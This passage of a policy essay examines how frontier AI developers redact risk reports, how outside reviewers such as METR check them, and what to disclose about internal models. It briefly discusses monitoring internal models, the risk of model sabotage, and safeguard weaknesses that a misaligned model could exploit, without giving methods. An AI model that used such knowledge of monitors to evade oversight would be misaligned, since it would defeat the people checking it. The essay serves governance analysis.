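Neither rule covers evidence that a company leaves out of a document instead of redacting. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerned Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on non-public evidence that the company had omitted rather than redacted. METR did not review whether the omission was appropriate. A redaction at least shows readers that something is missing. Developers should have to disclose when a conclusion depends on unpublished evidence, whether or not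 that evidence appeared in a draft.

### When an outsider must check

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Its answer to the problem of redactions is to give outside evaluators deep access, including to material the public can't read, and have them publish their evidence and conclusions.

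In a full external review under section 3.6 of Anthropic's policy, the company may withhold material from the reviewers only to comply with legal prohibitions or to preserve its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive. The company asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the report's reasoning, whether they agree with the stated reasons for the redactions, whether the redactions balance the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redacted material matters to their disagreements with the report. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

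Reviewers have to be able to keep secrets too. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. Evaluators may have their own secrets, such as test questions that a developer could train its model to answer if it saw them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) uses the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases where each side needs information that the other wants to keep private.

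This review is compulsory only for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models. A report is heavily redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this definition. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can also raise concerns. All staff with regular clearance received that version until July 2026, when Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the material had become too sensitive to share so widely.

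Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable. A model qualifies only if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is running at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automated research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls this "a very high bar".

When Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report, it had not concluded that its models met that standard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) both noted that the Trust had not used its power to request a review either. The compulsory procedure had therefore not yet applied. Mowshowitz thought the trustees should at least request a review next time.

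Voluntary reviews have taken place since 2025. In a pilot, Anthropic let METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team read all the redacted text in a risk report (Anthropic, 2025) and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2025) found them justified on balance. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

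Voluntary reviews can have weaker terms, though. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's section on misaligned models, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a veto can discourage criticism even if the company never uses it, and a compulsory review under section 3.6 would not give Anthropic that power.

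### Models that the public never sees

Secrecy is a bigger problem for models that a developer uses only internally, because outsiders cannot test them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) considers models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as conducting AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models. It divides the information developers should disclose into four categories and looks for ways to reduce the risks of disclosing each.

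| Category | Example of a disclosure | Main risks | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones | Reveals research strategy and may push rivals to speed up | Publish summaries, or publish after a short delay; give exact figures to regulators or trusted outsiders |
| Usage | How long models work without human steering | Reveals how the company works and attracts criticism | Describe uses generally in public and in detail to trusted outsiders |
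| Safeguards | How the company monitors models and tests the monitors | Shows attackers or misaligned models where the weaknesses are | Publish a redacted account and share documents through secure channels |
| Governance | Which uses the company prohibits and who has access | Exposes poor practices and may discourage companies from looking for them | Publish a summary and allow confidential reviews |

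Charnock and colleagues say a developer that can't answer everything should start with four questions. Which worrying behaviours does it monitor, and how would it respond to them? How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones? What safeguards does it use? What proportion of changes to the system that trains its frontier models does a human expert review, and how? They propose a new report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days.

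Most of these answers would reveal little to an attacker. A reader who learned that human experts reviewed 10% of those changes would know something important about the risk of a model committing sabotage, but not how to carry it out. The figure might embarrass the company. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that summaries and confidential reviews can't remove the risk to its reputation, but they argue that finding weaknesses early is worth that risk.

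They argue for their proposal but did not test it or estimate how many staff or how much time the reporting would require. They also accept that outsiders without access to the models would find it hard to verify a report. For now, they let developers decide which details go to the public and which to regulators, though this is the decision a company has most reason to make in its own favour.

### Dividing up the five-to-two decision

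A developer could make that division sentence by sentence. In the invented five-to-two decision, for example, suppose the two advisers who wanted to wait filed this note, whose full version names the method, the filter and the specialist.

> We would not release the model yet. The results may have stopped changing because the testers ran out of ideas. They never tried a method that worked on an earlier model. If it also works on this model, one of our filters will probably miss the resulting misuse. An outside specialist told us in confidence that she would start with this method. We asked for two more testers in March, and management refused. A new team could settle the question in a week.

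| Information | Who should read it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Testing lasted three weeks and the results stopped changing on day twelve | The public | Outsiders need it to judge the tests, and it tells an attacker very little |
| Retraining once brought out a hidden capability | The public | Researchers already know that retraining can do this |
| A competitor will launch a similar model soon | The public, without the date or the source | Readers should know about the pressure, but the source may have spoken in confidence |
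| The testers may have run out of ideas, and a new team could check in a week | The public | The objection could apply to almost any test |
| The name of the untried method and of the weak filter | The regulator, an outside reviewer and the staff who need it | Together they would tell an attacker where to begin |
| The specialist's name | The staff handling the dissent | Others can assess her argument without knowing who she is |
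| Management refused to provide two more testers | The public | It is embarrassing but not dangerous |

Under this division, the company could publish most of the dissent. The regulator would receive the passage that names the method and the filter, because the regulator can keep the information secret and may be able to act on it. Staff who don't test or repair the safeguards don't need that passage any more than the public does. Once the company has fixed the filter and tested the method, it should reconsider whether to publish the passage.

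The company should also check what the public sentences reveal together. If it published every method the testers had used except the one it was withholding, a knowledgeable reader might identify that one by elimination. It would be safer to describe the range of methods in general terms and give the full list to the regulator.

Even if the company leaves out the untried method because it is too dangerous to mention, someone outside may think of it and will have the model to try it on. The argument for keeping that sentence secret is therefore also an argument for doing the extra week of testing before release, which is awkward for the majority.

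### Whether "safety" can excuse any silence

A sceptic could object that a developer will cite safety whenever it wants to hide something. Outsiders can't judge a redaction without seeing the text it removes, and the company that chooses the redactions also benefits from them.

Anthropic's August report gives the sceptic some support. The company said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

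The public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the uncertainty. The omission mattered because Anthropic's threshold for compulsory review also involves the pace of AI progress doubling. It is hard to see how the missing sentence could have helped an attacker, and rivals already knew from the public version that the company's research was speeding up.

The usual reply to sceptics is that an independent reader can check a developer's claims. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers could not have discovered this disagreement from the public report alone, but they did not learn of it until November, more than three months after the date the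 report covered.

The reply is less convincing when applied to a larger study that METR published on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data for the study. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

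That justification involves both safety and business. Faster rivals could make a dangerous race worse, and they would also take customers from Anthropic. Both motives would lead the company to redact the same paragraphs, so nobody can tell from the redactions which one mattered more. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

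Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant. A second independent reader might reach a different conclusion. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has already gone further than her colleagues did in their review of the August report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her view that Anthropic seems to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If Anthropic agreed, it would have to commission a full external review of its next heavily redacted report.

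Redactions don't always leave readers so dependent on the reviewer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A reader who knows this can rely on the published argument. Every outside reviewer should have the right to tell readers whether redacted information was important to its conclusions.

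A company's willingness to show the hidden material to other readers is also some evidence of its motives. A company that fears attackers or rivals should be able to show a paragraph to a regulator that can keep it secret, while one that fears criticism will probably resist that too. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in METR's assessment but accepted them as a condition of having the assessment at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Reviewers could also check whether a company publishes the same kind of detail when the results are flattering. A developer that describes a test at length when the model passes, but calls the test sensitive when the model fails, is probably protecting its reputation.

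Independent review doesn't work if the reader sees too little. She may approve a redaction only because she doesn't know enough to question it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often have limited time, information and access to models. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

Even a well-informed reviewer can only object to a redaction, not overrule it. Under the terms of METR's November assessment, Anthropic decided what to remove, and METR could report that Anthropic had removed material. Anthropic could strengthen this check by letting its financially independent trustees read the disputed passages in private and decide whether to redact them.
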